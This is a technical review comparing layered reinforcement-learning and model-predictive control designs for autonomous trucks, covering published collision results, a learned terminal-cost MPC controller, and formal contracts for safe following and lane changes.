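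| Set-point policy above a controller that ignores the vehicle ahead | The new action set without gap-keeping |
| IDM with fixed set-points and no lane changes | The risk that remains without any learned decisions |

An earlier study suggests that the single-layer design need not fail so often. Pathare and colleagues based their single-layer agent on the 2020 agent by Hoel and colleagues, which also set the truck's acceleration and lane once a second. Hoel's truck drove among 25 cars, with slower vehicles placed ahead of it and faster ones behind. The agents soon learned to brake and completed all 100 test drives without a collision, although the standard DQN version had occasional collisions later in training. They used a different kind of network from the agents in the cost study. They also trained for five million steps, whereas the training times in the cost study are for runs of one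 million.

The 2020 agent completed 100 drives without a failure, which suggests that the failure rate near 29 per cent reflects one trained agent rather than single-layer control in general. The result does not show that the 2020 agent is safer than the two-layer truck, because a truck that fails in 1.6 per cent of drives still has a 20 per cent chance of completing 100 in a row.

Hoel and colleagues also tested the agents in two situations outside their training. In the first, a stationary vehicle blocked the truck's lane and slower traffic prevented a lane change. The standard DQN agent braked too late and hit the vehicle, having trained only with cars that drove at 15 m/s or faster. The IDM doesn't depend on such training because its formula covers a stationary vehicle ahead. In the second, the agent moved into the path of a car approaching from behind at 55 m/s, and the car could not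 brake in time. A two-layer truck could make the same mistake, since its IDM responds only to the vehicle ahead.

### One agent for speed and lane

The 2018 experiment by Hoel and colleagues is closer to a controlled test of whether the agent or an IDM should choose the speed. Their lane-only agent had three actions (stay, left and right) and left the speed to an IDM with fixed settings. Their joint agent had six actions: change lanes left or right, hold its speed, accelerate at 2 m/s², or brake at 2 or 9 m/s². Both agents chose an action once a second and drove a truck 800 m among eight cars.

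The researchers also compared a fully connected network with a convolutional one. The fully connected network has separate weights for each position in its input list, so it must learn how to interpret a nearby car separately for each position. The convolutional network applies the same weights to every car and then keeps the strongest response, so the order of the list doesn't matter. The researchers trained each combination five times and evaluated it at regular intervals on 1,000 random drives.

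| Network | Agent | Collision-free drives | Performance index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Lane only | 100% | 1.01 |
| Convolutional | Speed and lane | 100% | 1.10 |
| Fully connected | Lane only | 98% | 0.98 |
| Fully connected | Speed and lane | 86% | 0.96 |

The index is the share of the route completed multiplied by the truck's speed relative to that of a rule-based driver that combines the IDM with MOBIL. With no collisions, the index equals this relative speed, so the joint agent with the convolutional network drove about 9 per cent faster than the lane-only agent.

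Some of that advantage may have come from abilities that a loaded truck does not have. The joint agent accelerated at 2 m/s², while the IDM's maximum was 0.7 m/s². At 20 m/s, a 40-tonne truck would need 1,600 kW to accelerate that hard. The joint agent could also follow much more closely. Its reward penalised only gaps below 4.8 m, about a quarter of a second at 20 m/s, whereas the IDM's time gap was 1.6 s. Hoel and colleagues do not report following distances, so it is unclear how much of the 9 per cent came from better coordination of speed and lane.

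The two studies are consistent if the benefit of separating the layers depends on how well the agent learns. With the fully connected network, handing speed control to the IDM cut failures from 14 to 2 per cent, a seven-fold reduction. Pathare and colleagues found an 18-fold reduction using the default settings of a standard software library, whose usual PPO network for this kind of input is also fully connected. With the convolutional network, the joint agent learned to keep its distance without the IDM, so there were no collisions for the IDM to prevent.

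Hoel and colleagues trained the weaker network for longer, up to 20 million iterations, and got the same results. In the cost study, explicitly giving the single-layer agent the distance to the vehicle ahead did help, which also suggests that plain networks have trouble working out which car matters. Repeating the 2026 comparison with a convolutional network in both designs would show how much of the 18-fold reduction remains.

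Judging by the lane-only agent, the two-layer truck's 8 remaining failures in the 2026 test may have come mostly from lane changes. Early in training, the lane-only agent stayed in its lane and had no collisions with either network, although it often got stuck behind slower vehicles. The version with the fully connected network began to crash only after it started changing lanes.

### Layers without gap-keeping

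More recent comparisons, made with simulated cars, do not consistently favour layered control. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, tested eight methods on a three-lane motorway. In their own design, an upper policy chooses a lane and a target point about once a second, and a learned lower policy steers and accelerates every 0.1 s. An optional safety mechanism estimates the risk of each planned path. If the risk is too high, the mechanism searches for a safer target and can shift the control command towards the one a cautious controller would give. The cautious controller uses the IDM for speed.

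| Method | Collision rate | Average speed | Lane changes per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer PPO | 0.01% | 8.87 m/s | 1.11 |
| Learned manoeuvres, conventional controller | 0.33% | 10.43 m/s | 6.22 |
| Learned manoeuvres, learned controller, one timescale | 0.29% | 9.99 m/s | 5.68 |
| Learned manoeuvres, learned controller, two timescales | 0.09% | 11.03 m/s | 7.62 |
| Jin and colleagues' design without the safety mechanism | 0.07% | 12.68 m/s | 8.19 |
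| Jin and colleagues' design with the safety mechanism | 0.03% | 12.61 m/s | 8.03 |

Jin and colleagues do not define the collision rate. It cannot be the share of drives that end in a collision, because the smallest nonzero share of 100 test drives is 1 per cent. The rates are still useful for comparing the methods.

The method most like the two-layer truck had the highest collision rate. Its lower layer was a PID controller, a standard feedback controller that corrects the difference between a target and the measured value. Such a controller does not normally account for the vehicle ahead, so it will follow a target speed even when that speed is unsafe. The IDM would slow down to keep its distance, which suggests that gap-keeping matters more to the truck's result than having two layers.

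Single-layer PPO had the lowest collision rate, but it drove slowly and seldom changed lanes. Jin and colleagues call it over-conservative. Per lane change, it collided more than twice as often as their full design, and the PID method collided about six times as often as PPO.

The table also allows a rough test of control frequency, because the two methods with learned manoeuvres and learned controllers are similar apart from their timing. The collision rate was 0.29 per cent when both layers worked on one timescale and 0.09 per cent when the lower layer acted ten times as often as the upper one. On recorded German motorway traffic, the rates were 0.21 and 0.08 per cent. Fast lower-level control may therefore explain part of the truck's improvement as well, although these two methods come from different research groups and may differ in other ways.

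De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, ran something close to the missing test of a single-layer agent with automatic gap-keeping. They gave the same safety limits to a single-layer policy and to three layered ones. The limits come from a braking rule:

min(Δx, Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b) > Δx_safe

Here Δx is the distance between two vehicles, v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leader and follower, and b is their maximum braking rate. The follower must be far enough from the leader now, and the safe distance Δx_safe must still remain between them if both brake to a standstill. At every time step, the limits restrict the policy to changes of speed and lateral position that satisfy the rule.

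No policy crashed in training or evaluation, with or without layers. The braking rule was enough to prevent collisions in this experiment. The layered policies, which chose among predefined options such as changing lanes or speed, consistently took about 5 s to change lanes, while the single-layer policy's lane changes varied and were often too abrupt. That consistency would matter more for a truck because a quick lane change can bring it close to rolling over.

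The hybrid policy, which picks a lane manoeuvre from a list but sets the speed as a continuous value, earned the highest average reward and varied least between training runs. A policy limited to one option at a time, much like the truck's, learned more slowly and held its speed constant during lane changes. De Cooman and Suykens used the same braking rate for both vehicles, which would be unsafe for a loaded truck behind a car that can stop in a shorter distance.

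### Safe driving that never overtakes

A low collision rate can mean that an agent avoids difficult manoeuvres. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill, 2025) describes tests in which a car was stuck behind one slow vehicle, with a second blocking the next lane. To get past, the car had to slow down, move across behind the second vehicle and then overtake. In 300 tests, the single-layer agent had no accidents but never escaped. The layered agent escaped in 97.67 per cent of tests and had an accident in 2.33 per cent (7 tests). It averaged 13.42 m/s, compared with 10.29 m/s for the single-layer agent.

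The discount factor helps explain the difference. It was 0.8, so a reward ten decisions ahead counted for only 11 per cent of an immediate one, and slowing down to overtake later was worth little. Zhang and colleagues first trained the upper layer with a rule-based controller beneath it, and let the upper layer set a new goal only after the car had reached the previous one. Each decision then covered more time, so the reward for overtaking was fewer decisions away. They then replaced the rule-based controller with a learned one. The tests do not show whether the accidents came from the overtaking decisions or from how the learned controller carried them out.

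Pathare and colleagues' result differs from this one because their two-layer truck had far fewer failures with only a small loss of speed. Their single-layer agent drove at 19.43 m/s and crashed often, rather than being overcautious, so the IDM had much more to correct.

### Where the boundary lies

The commands passed between the layers can matter as much as the number of layers. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of reinforcement learning to drive simulated vehicles. The vehicles had substantially fewer collisions when the model chose manoeuvres and the simulator's route planner carried them out than when the model issued control commands directly.

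Choosing manoeuvres also led to fewer collisions than another two-layer design, in which the model set a path point by point and a separate controller followed it. Gu and colleagues attribute the success of the manoeuvre commands to the simulator's handling of feasibility and physical limits. In the truck, the time-gap command is similar because the IDM sets how hard the truck brakes. The lane-change command leaves much less to the controller, which moves the truck sideways as soon as the policy issues the command.

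Training can also change collision rates as much as architecture does. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), driving policies learned by practising against copies of themselves. In one of the two evaluation settings, the share of tests in which the policy caused a collision fell 13-fold, from 42.8 per cent with 10 training maps to 3.2 per cent with 10,000. Pathare and colleagues trained both of their agents on one simple stretch of motorway, so more varied training might narrow the gap between them.

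## Predictive controllers that use a learned value function

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) enforces no explicit constraints, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. To add such constraints, Hamze and colleagues replaced it with model predictive control (MPC) in their October 2026 controller, which also uses the learned network for a different purpose.

### Planning a short way ahead

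An MPC controller repeats the same cycle several times a second:

1. It measures the state of the truck and the traffic.
2. It predicts how the traffic will move over a short horizon of N steps.
3. It searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, within stated limits.
4. It carries out the first action, discards the rest and starts again.

Starting again each time corrects for earlier prediction errors. The total cost of a plan is

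ℓ(x₀, u₀) + γℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + γᴺ⁻¹ℓ(x_N₋₁, u_N₋₁) + γᴺV_f(x_N)

where x is the state, u the action, ℓ the cost of one step and γ the discount factor. The last term, V_f, is the terminal cost, which stands for everything that happens after the horizon.

Setting V_f to zero makes everything after the horizon free. A controller that plans 1 s ahead then has no reason to slow down for a car it will reach in 5 s. A longer horizon helps, but takes more computing time and relies on predictions that get worse with distance. The ideal terminal cost is the optimal value function V\*, which satisfies

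V\*(x) = min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + γV\*(next state)]

If V_f = V\*, planning one step ahead gives the best possible decision, because V\* already includes all later costs. Nobody can calculate V\* for real traffic, so the controller has to use an estimate. Hamze and colleagues cite a result by Bertsekas that planning a few steps ahead corrects much of the error in a rough estimate. The result assumes that the predictions within the horizon are right.

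### The October 2026 truck controller

The controller plans up to five steps ahead, each lasting 0.2 s. It can choose among five accelerations from −2 to 2 m/s² and three lane commands (left, right and stay). Speeds are spaced 0.2 m/s apart on a grid, which is the speed that an acceleration of 1 m/s² adds in one step.

Dynamic programming finds the lowest-cost plan by working backwards. The program first assigns a terminal cost to every state the truck could reach at the end of the horizon. For each state one step earlier, it tries every permitted action, adds the cost of that action to the discounted cost of the state it leads to, and stores the action with the lowest total, along with that total. When it reaches the present, it reads off the first action. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Truck Driving*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Hamze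 and Houshmand (2026) report processing a grid of about 4.6 million states in 17 ms.

The grid leaves out the surrounding vehicles because each one would multiply the grid's size. The controller predicts their movements once, assuming that they keep their lanes and current accelerations, and holds the predictions fixed while it plans. After 1 s, the standard deviation of the position error was below 15 cm. A more elaborate method, in which the predicted vehicles reacted to each other, did worse, partly because the front vehicle within sensor range had no visible leader and the method predicted that it would speed up. Because the predictions are fixed, a plan cannot allow for a driver who makes room for the truck or closes the gap.

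In the main tests, the researchers added random errors to the measured position, speed and acceleration of each vehicle. The uncertainty in a vehicle's position i steps ahead is then

σᵢ² = σ_s² + (iΔt)²σ_v² + (½i(i − 1)Δt²)²σ_a²

where Δt is 0.2 s and the three σ terms on the right are the standard deviations of the measurement errors. The controller widens its required gap, 5 m plus 2 s of travel, by 2.33σᵢ, which corresponds to a 1 per cent risk at that step. If the errors were 0.5 m, 0.5 m/s and 0.5 m/s², the extra margin would grow from 1.2 m after one step to 1.7 m after five.

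That is small beside a required gap of 55 m at 25 m/s, but the cost function penalises it heavily. Each step adds 1,000 times the square of any shortfall in metres, so being 1.7 m too close adds about 2,900. The other everyday terms are far smaller: the square of the speed's difference from 25 m/s, the square of the acceleration, 10 for starting a lane change (more if it follows soon after another) and 2 for each lane to the left of the slow lane. A collision adds 100 million.

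A Deep Q-Network (DQN) supplies the terminal cost. It trained in the same simulator with a reward of −10⁻⁵ times the step cost, so reversing the sign and scale of its best action value gives an estimate in the optimiser's own units:

V_f(x) = −10⁵ max Q(x, u)

The two cost functions have to match. When the researchers trained networks with a heavier weight on speed, training remained stable but the combined controller performed worse. The discount factor also had to be chosen carefully. At 0.98 per step, a cost 10 s ahead counts for 36 per cent of an immediate one. At 0.995, the trained policy avoided collisions by almost stopping, much like the crawling trucks in the cost study.

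### A different division of labour

The optimiser chooses both acceleration and lane five times a second, so the network estimates long-term value but issues no commands. The network does not choose set-points either, because the desired speed and the 2 s gap are constants in the cost function.

The network still strongly influences the choice of plan. If every future step had the same cost, the first three would make up 6 per cent of the discounted total and the network's estimate the other 94 per cent. The explicit model therefore determines the choice of plan mainly when something with a very high cost, such as a collision, would happen within the planned 0.6 s. An engineer can inspect each term in the cost of each planned step, but most of the difference between two ordinary plans comes from a single number produced by a network with two layers of 256 units.

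### Results from 100 drives

Hamze and colleagues tested each controller in 100 drives of up to 300 s on a three-lane road. Traffic density was about one vehicle per 100 m of lane, and desired speeds ranged from 20 to 30 m/s. In the table, "hybrid" means MPC with the learned terminal cost, and plain MPC has a terminal cost of zero.

| Controller | Steps planned | Collisions | Cost per step (standard deviation) | Cost per step without sensor errors | Computing time per step |
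|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 1 | 86% | 234,519 (233,924) | 241,871 | 2.5 ms |
| MPC | 2 | 0% | 1,769 (3,076) | 1,084 | 4.3 ms |
| MPC | 5 | 0% | 754 (2,019) | 448 | 17.5 ms |
| DQN alone | – | 0% | 551 (1,029) | Not reported | 0.3 ms |
| Hybrid | 1 | 0% | 1,475 (1,692) | 883 | 29.1 ms |
| Hybrid | 2 | 0% | 585 (1,380) | 257 | 52.8 ms |
| Hybrid | 3 | 0% | 329 (1,488) | 1,015 | 91.6 ms |
| Hybrid | 4 | 0% | 979 (2,947) | 300 | 161.4 ms |
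| Hybrid | 5 | 1% | 1,872 (8,333) | 2,178 | 176.0 ms |

The 86 per cent figure is weak evidence about MPC in general, because one-step MPC in this form can never brake. It minimises only the cost of the present state and action. Braking cannot change the present speed or gap, so it only adds the acceleration penalty, and the total cost is always lowest at zero acceleration. The results fit this, with an average speed of exactly 25 m/s and no acceleration cost.

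With a second step, braking lowers the controller's total penalty. Suppose the truck is doing 25 m/s, 54 m behind a car doing 20 m/s. If it holds its speed, it will be 2 m too close after 0.2 s, for a penalty of 4,000. If it brakes at 2 m/s², the gap is hardly any larger, but the required gap shrinks by 0.8 m because the truck is slower. The penalty for being too close falls to about 1,350, and braking adds a penalty of 4. The 2 s rule therefore already provides most of the foresight that plain MPC needs to avoid rear-end collisions.

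The researchers also tried a terminal cost that was not learned. At the end of each plan, the program simulated a simple driver for another 10 or 20 steps and added up the costs. With one planned step, the truck still crashed in 39 per cent of drives with the 10-step simulation and 43 per cent with the 20-step one. With two to five planned steps, it crashed in 0 to 2 per cent with the shorter simulation and 2 to 4 per cent with the longer one. The simulated neighbouring vehicles never changed lanes, so simulating further ahead mostly added error.

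### How much the differences mean

The hybrid truck had no collisions in 100 drives, but its true collision rate could be as high as 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The drives total 8.3 hours, so a truck that crashed on average once every 2.8 hours would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing them without a collision. The five-step hybrid's single collision does not show that it is more dangerous than the three-step version, which itself crashed once in the tests without sensor errors.

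The cost figures are nearly as uncertain. With 100 drives, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, or 149 for the three-step hybrid and 103 for the DQN alone. If the runs were independent, the difference of 222 between these two controllers would be about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The difference from five-step MPC, 425, is about 1.7 standard errors. According to Hamze and Houshmand, every controller faced the same 100 traffic seeds, so a drive-by-drive comparison might give a clearer answer, but the paper does not include one. It is also unclear whether the DQN's result includes sensor errors, because the paper lists it with the noisy tests, but the thesis has noisy tests only for the other controllers.

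Part of the three-step hybrid's lead also comes from choosing the best of five horizons. Without sensor errors, the order changes completely, and the two- and four-step hybrids do best. A single collision can change the order because it adds 100 million to the total, which raises the average over 150,000 steps by 667. Without its one collision, the three-step hybrid would have scored about 344 instead of 1,015.

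In one statistically clear comparison, the one-step hybrid had a cost of 1,475 and the DQN alone had a cost of 551, a difference of more than four standard errors. This goes against the theory, which says that adding a step of planning to the same network should improve on the network's own choices. The network trained without the widened gaps, which may explain part of the result. Another possible reason is that an optimiser comparing many end states tends to pick those whose cost the network underestimates. Longer plans reach more end states, which could also be why the hybrid got worse beyond three steps.

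The controllers differ little in physical terms. Nearly all of the cost comes from gaps that are too short. For a required gap of around 50 m, the three-step hybrid's average cost of 309 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shortfall of 56 cm, compared with 73 cm for the DQN alone and 86 cm for five-step MPC. The standard deviations are several times the means, so a few bad drives probably account for much of each figure.

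The weights barely penalise staying left, a side effect of which the paper does not discuss: the three-step hybrid must have spent at least 73 per cent of its time in the leftmost of the three lanes, which many countries close to heavy trucks. Its average left-lane penalty was 3.46, which at 2 per lane puts the truck on average 1.73 lanes from the rightmost lane. Five-step MPC averaged about half a lane from the rightmost lane. Driving in the leftmost lane carries a penalty of only 4 per step, the same as a gap shortfall of 6 cm.

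The hybrid also appears slower, at 21.1 m/s against 22.6 m/s for five-step MPC. However, the speeds in all ten of the thesis's simulated-driver results equal 25 minus the square root of the speed cost, to two decimals, so they seem to have been calculated from that cost instead of averaged directly. If so, they understate the true mean whenever the speed varies.

The three-step hybrid takes five times as long as five-step MPC, although Hamze and colleagues present its short horizon as a saving in computation. If plain MPC's computing time kept growing at the same rate, it could plan about eight steps in the hybrid's 92 ms, but nobody tested this. The hybrid could probably run faster. A lane change blocks further lane commands for 2 s, so a three-step plan can contain only one lane change, and there are at most 875 possible plans. A program could score all of their end states in one batch.

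The largest gap in the experiment is that it does not include a truck with a learned policy above a rule-based controller for comparison, even though the paper begins with the weakness of that design.

### Penalties instead of constraints

No plan can break the hybrid's limits on speed, acceleration and repeated lane changes, but the distance to other vehicles has no such hard limit, so the paper's claim that the hybrid keeps MPC's "exact constraint handling" is only partly true. The paper first writes the safe gap as a constraint that must hold with a stated probability, but the program it then describes replaces this constraint with the quadratic penalty and the fixed collision cost. Hamze and Houshmand acknowledge this, describing most of the safety requirements as large penalty terms.

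A penalty always leaves the controller a least bad option. With a hard constraint, it would have no permitted plan when a car cuts in 10 m ahead, because no action can restore a 50 m gap at once. However, a penalty also lets the optimiser trade one danger for another. Early versions did this when the truck was stuck behind a slow vehicle with a fast car coming up in the next lane. Staying in lane incurred a front-gap penalty at every step, while changing lanes incurred a rear-gap penalty only once, because the controller ignores vehicles behind it in its own lane. The truck therefore pulled out and the car hit it from behind.

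Suppose that the truck is doing 20 m/s and is 25 m too close to its leader. Over five steps, staying costs more than 2.5 million even if the truck brakes. A car doing 30 m/s only 20 m behind in the next lane is 45 m closer than the rule allows, which costs 2.0 million, once. Changing lanes is cheaper. The researchers closed the loophole with the penalty for followers that cannot brake in time, which applies when the rear gap is shorter than

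(v_behind − v_truck)²/2b

With the braking rate b set to 2 m/s², the limit here is 25 m, so the optimiser now stays in its lane. The rule doesn't account for reaction time, though a driver who takes 1 s to react uses up 10 m. The researchers found this loophole because the truck crashed in simulation, and there is no proof that it was the only one.

Another mismatch is that a lane change takes 2 s, while the longest plan covers 1 s. The optimiser treats the truck as moving to the new lane immediately, and from the first step it measures the front gap only to the new leader. A 2.55 m wide truck in 3.2 m lanes would remain partly in the old lane for about 1.8 s. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, it would come 9 m closer to its old leader in that time with no penalty in the plan.

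Hard constraints alone would not keep the truck safe beyond the planning horizon. Classical MPC handles this with a terminal set, a group of end states from which a safe continuation always exists. Hamze and colleagues explain that they could not construct one because other vehicles can move in next to the truck after the plan ends. In their setup, the truck brakes at no more than 2 m/s² and needs 156 m to stop from 25 m/s, but its sensors reach only 150 m. If a stationary vehicle blocked the truck's way, no plan would be safe, however long. The vehicles in the test traffic had desired speeds of 20 m/s or more, so this situation seldom if ever arose.

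### Learning the manoeuvre and leaving the rest to MPC

A more conventional design keeps the two layers and replaces only the IDM. *A Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control Architecture* (Albarella, Lui and colleagues, 2023) trained a Double DQN, a DQN variant that reduces overestimation of action values, to drive a simulated car. Its five actions are nearly the same as the Chalmers truck's: change lanes left or right, keep going, or lengthen or shorten the time gap by 0.1 s. Two MPC controllers, one for speed and one for steering, plan 4 s ahead. They limit acceleration, steering angle and steering rate, and the speed controller requires a gap of at least 2 m to the vehicle ahead.

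In a test without traffic to negotiate, the car moved into a free lane and accelerated from 25 to 33 m/s. The MPC kept its acceleration below 1.2 m/s², while the IDM reached the car's limit of 2.4 m/s². In denser random traffic, the final agent still had a collision rate of about 4 per cent. Lane changes are the likely cause, because the first agent, which never changed lanes, avoided frontal collisions. The steering controller's limits keep the car on the road, but its optimisation problem doesn't include other vehicles, so the MPC will carry out a lane change even if the network selects an occupied space.

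The limits on following distance also ensure a safe gap only if their parameters are well chosen. The network may shorten the time gap to 0.1 s, which gives a target distance of 6.3 m at 33 m/s. The controller can therefore satisfy every constraint while tailgating, and it assumes when planning that the leader will not brake.

Other designs feed information from the MPC back to the learned policy or let the policy adjust more of the MPC. In *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (2019), a learned policy decides when to go, and its reward includes feedback from the MPC, which can predict collisions. The policy can thus learn which decisions the MPC can carry out. In *Chance-Aware Lane Change with High-Level Model Predictive Control Through Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the policy sets the MPC's target position and also adjusts its cost terms, which earned more reward in training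 than setting the target alone. Learned targets may also be safer than fixed ones. Hamze and colleagues report that Brito and colleagues found markedly more collisions in dense merging traffic when their MPC followed a hand-tuned target speed instead of a learned one.

### Choosing from tested settings

Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, restrict the network much more tightly. Every 1.6 s, it picks one of 26 preset sets of weights for an MPC that steers a simulated Volkswagen van around racetracks. The weights apply to errors in position, heading and speed. To find suitable sets, the researchers ran an automatic search that tried 450 and rejected any that broke the acceleration limits or let the van stray too far from its line. They chose the 26 from the rest, including some that work better on straights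 and others that work better in bends.

Even before training, when its choices were arbitrary, the network drove about as well as an MPC an expert had tuned by hand. After training, it balanced speed and position errors better than any single set of MPC weights, including on a track it had not trained on. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) continues the research on learned weights.

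This approach is attractive for trucks because engineers can test every set of weights before the network may use it, perhaps with separate catalogues for full and empty trailers. Zarrouki and colleagues also say that even an untrained agent guarantees safe performance, but their tests do not establish this. The search tested each set by holding the weights constant for a whole drive, whereas the network chooses from the catalogue about 68 times in a 110 s drive. Switching between controllers that are each stable can still produce an unstable system. The untrained network also used only part of the catalogue, and the racetracks were empty, so none of the 26 sets has been tested around other vehicles.

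## Specifying and proving what each layer owes the other

Separate tests of the tactical layer and the low-level controller can miss faults that arise only when the two work together. A contract addresses these faults by stating what one layer guarantees if the other layer and the traffic meet stated assumptions. Contracts are especially useful when the tactical layer is a neural network, because engineers can prove that the controller stays safe whatever the network commands.

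### How the interface can fail

A command may not do what its name suggests. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, found an example in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. Its default "brake" action lowers a reference speed by 5 m/s, and a low-level controller brings the car to that speed. If the car is doing 10 m/s and the reference is 20 m/s, braking lowers the reference to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. The Chalmers truck has the same kind of interface. At 20 m/s on an empty road with a desired speed of 25 m/s, the command to slow down sets the desired speed to 24 m/s, and the truck keeps accelerating. De Cooman and Suykens avoid this by calculating each new target from the car's current speed.

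Commands can also build up faster than the truck can carry them out. In the multi-objective study, the policy needs 5 s to request an extra 5 m/s, and the truck gains only 0.5 m/s in that time. Cancelling the request then takes five more commands, and the policy cannot observe the set-point it is cancelling. *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* (Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues, 2016) describes a related weakness in early adaptive cruise control, which adjusted the speed command to an existing cruise-control unit. In field tests, prototypes responded more slowly than with direct control of throttle and brakes.

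An outdated lane-change command is more dangerous than an outdated speed or gap set-point, which does little harm as long as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) keeps measuring the gap. If a lane-change command arrives 1 s late while a car is closing at 10 m/s, the gap is 10 m shorter than the one the policy evaluated, so the command needs a time stamp and an expiry time. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Component-based CPS Verification*, write such limits into contracts, which can bound the range of an exchanged value, the size of each change and the rate of change. In one of their cases, which resembles the truck's interface, a control centre sends a train a target speed and permission to use a stretch of track.

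A sequence of commands can cause trouble even if each one is acceptable by itself. Hoel and colleagues' 2018 agent drove between two lanes by repeatedly requesting lane changes, each of which moved the steering model's target back to the other lane before the truck had arrived. The researchers stopped this with a penalty of 1 point per lane change, as much as the agent earned in a second at full speed. A penalty only discourages the behaviour, but the interface could reject a command to reverse a lane change in progress unless it is meant to abort the manoeuvre.

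The later Chalmers truck avoids this problem but cannot abort a lane change. De Cooman and Suykens attach explicit start and stop conditions to each manoeuvre. A lane change ends early if the car drops below 3 m/s or if the predicted result becomes unsafe. An emergency option that brakes while holding the car's lateral position is always available. An aborted lane change can therefore leave the car between lanes until the policy chooses a new manoeuvre. The prediction is also crude, because it places the car in the target lane at once and leaves every other vehicle where it is, although the manoeuvre takes about 5 s. Repeating the check at every time step partly makes up for this.

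Parts of the system can also measure distances in traffic differently. In the multi-objective study by Pathare and colleagues, the lane-change filter's front-bumper distances are 4.8 m longer than the IDM's gap to the same car, so a distance limit set for one is wrong for the other.

Finally, engineers may change the controller or the brakes after training. Prebet and colleagues trained a network in a simulator where braking always had full force. When they tested it with the weakest braking the specification allowed, behind a car making an emergency stop, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives. The test changed both the brakes and the traffic, so it does not show how much the weaker brakes contributed to the crashes.

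A proof can still hold after such a change if the new controller is a refinement of the old one, that is, if it never does anything the proved model forbids. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* proves an abstract design safe, shows that a detailed design refines it, and suggests the same route for controllers that engineers optimise for fuel or comfort. The policy's learned expectations do not carry over in the same way. A refined controller may be just as safe but respond more slowly, and the policy would still choose manoeuvres that suited the old one.

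### A contract for following another vehicle

In 2011 Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved a rule for safe following that can serve as the core of a contract. It rests on these assumptions:

- The leader never reverses and never brakes harder than B.
- The truck can always brake at b or harder, and b is no greater than B.
- The truck never accelerates faster than A.
- The controller receives correct measurements and can make the brakes respond at least every ε seconds.
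- No other vehicle enters the gap.

Under these assumptions, the controller guarantees that the truck will not hit its leader, whichever desired speed and time gap the policy chooses. The argument uses a margin

M = s + v_l²/2B − v²/2b

where s is the bumper-to-bumper gap, v_l the leader's speed and v the truck's speed. M is the distance that would remain if both vehicles braked to a standstill now, the leader as hard as possible and the truck at its guaranteed minimum. The controller may use the IDM's acceleration only if

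M > (1 + A/b)(vε + Aε²/2)

Otherwise it must brake at b or harder.

To see why this keeps the gap safe from one step to the next, take the rate at which M changes:

dM/dt = v_l(1 + a_l/B) − v(1 + a/b)

where a_l and a are the accelerations of the leader and the truck. The leader's term is never negative, because a_l is never below −B. If the truck brakes at b or harder, its own term cannot reduce M either. If it does anything else, M falls by at most v(1 + A/b) per second, and the truck's speed rises by at most A per second. Over ε seconds, the total loss is at most (1 + A/b)(vε + Aε²/2), exactly the reserve that the rule requires. M is therefore still positive at the next update, and the same reasoning applies again.

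A positive M also rules out a collision. At the moment of a collision, the gap is zero and the truck is at least as fast as the leader, so M cannot be positive, because b is no greater than B.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s, 50 m apart, with the earlier dry-road assumptions of b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, and with A = 0.1 m/s². M is 26.6 m and the required reserve is 12.8 m, so the truck may follow the IDM. If the leader now brakes as hard as it can while the truck holds its speed for the 0.5 s delay, M falls by 12.5 m to 14.1 m. The truck then brakes at 5 m/s², which keeps M constant, and the vehicles stop 14.1 m apart.

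The update time strongly affects what the rule allows. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) examines this effect for cars that receive updates by radio. A longer timeout makes it more likely that an update arrives in time, but lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime. For the truck at 25 m/s with a 40 m gap, the rule could permit an acceleration of at most 1.5 m/s² with an update time of 0.5 s, and at most 0.5 m/s² with 0.6 s. At 0.7 s, the truck would have to brake.

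The choice of set-points cannot break the guarantee, but poor ones would trigger the braking rule repeatedly. The contract should therefore permit only time gaps at which the truck settles with enough reserve. With a desired speed of 25 m/s and Hoel's IDM settings, a truck following a leader at 20 m/s settles 28.6, 54.7 and 80.7 m behind it for time gaps of 1, 2 and 3 s, respectively.

| Conditions | Truck's braking b | Leader's braking B | Gap required at 20 m/s | Permitted time gaps |
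|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 25.2 m | 1, 2 and 3 s |
| Wet road | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 37.0 m | 2 and 3 s |
| Hot truck brakes | 2.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 65.4 m | 3 s |

The policy cannot observe these conditions, so the controller would have to signal to it which settings are available. In the Chalmers design, the controller does not send the policy information about the controller's limits.

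### Why a lane change breaks the argument

The proof follows one leader over time. When the truck changes lanes, a different vehicle becomes the leader, and M can jump to any value.

Suppose the truck is doing 22 m/s, 60 m behind a car doing 20 m/s. On a dry road, M is 36.6 m. The truck then changes lanes to a position 20 m behind a car doing 18 m/s, and M drops to −8.2 m. If the new leader keeps its speed, gentle braking will avoid a collision. If the new leader makes an emergency stop, the truck will hit it even if the truck brakes at 5 m/s² without delay.

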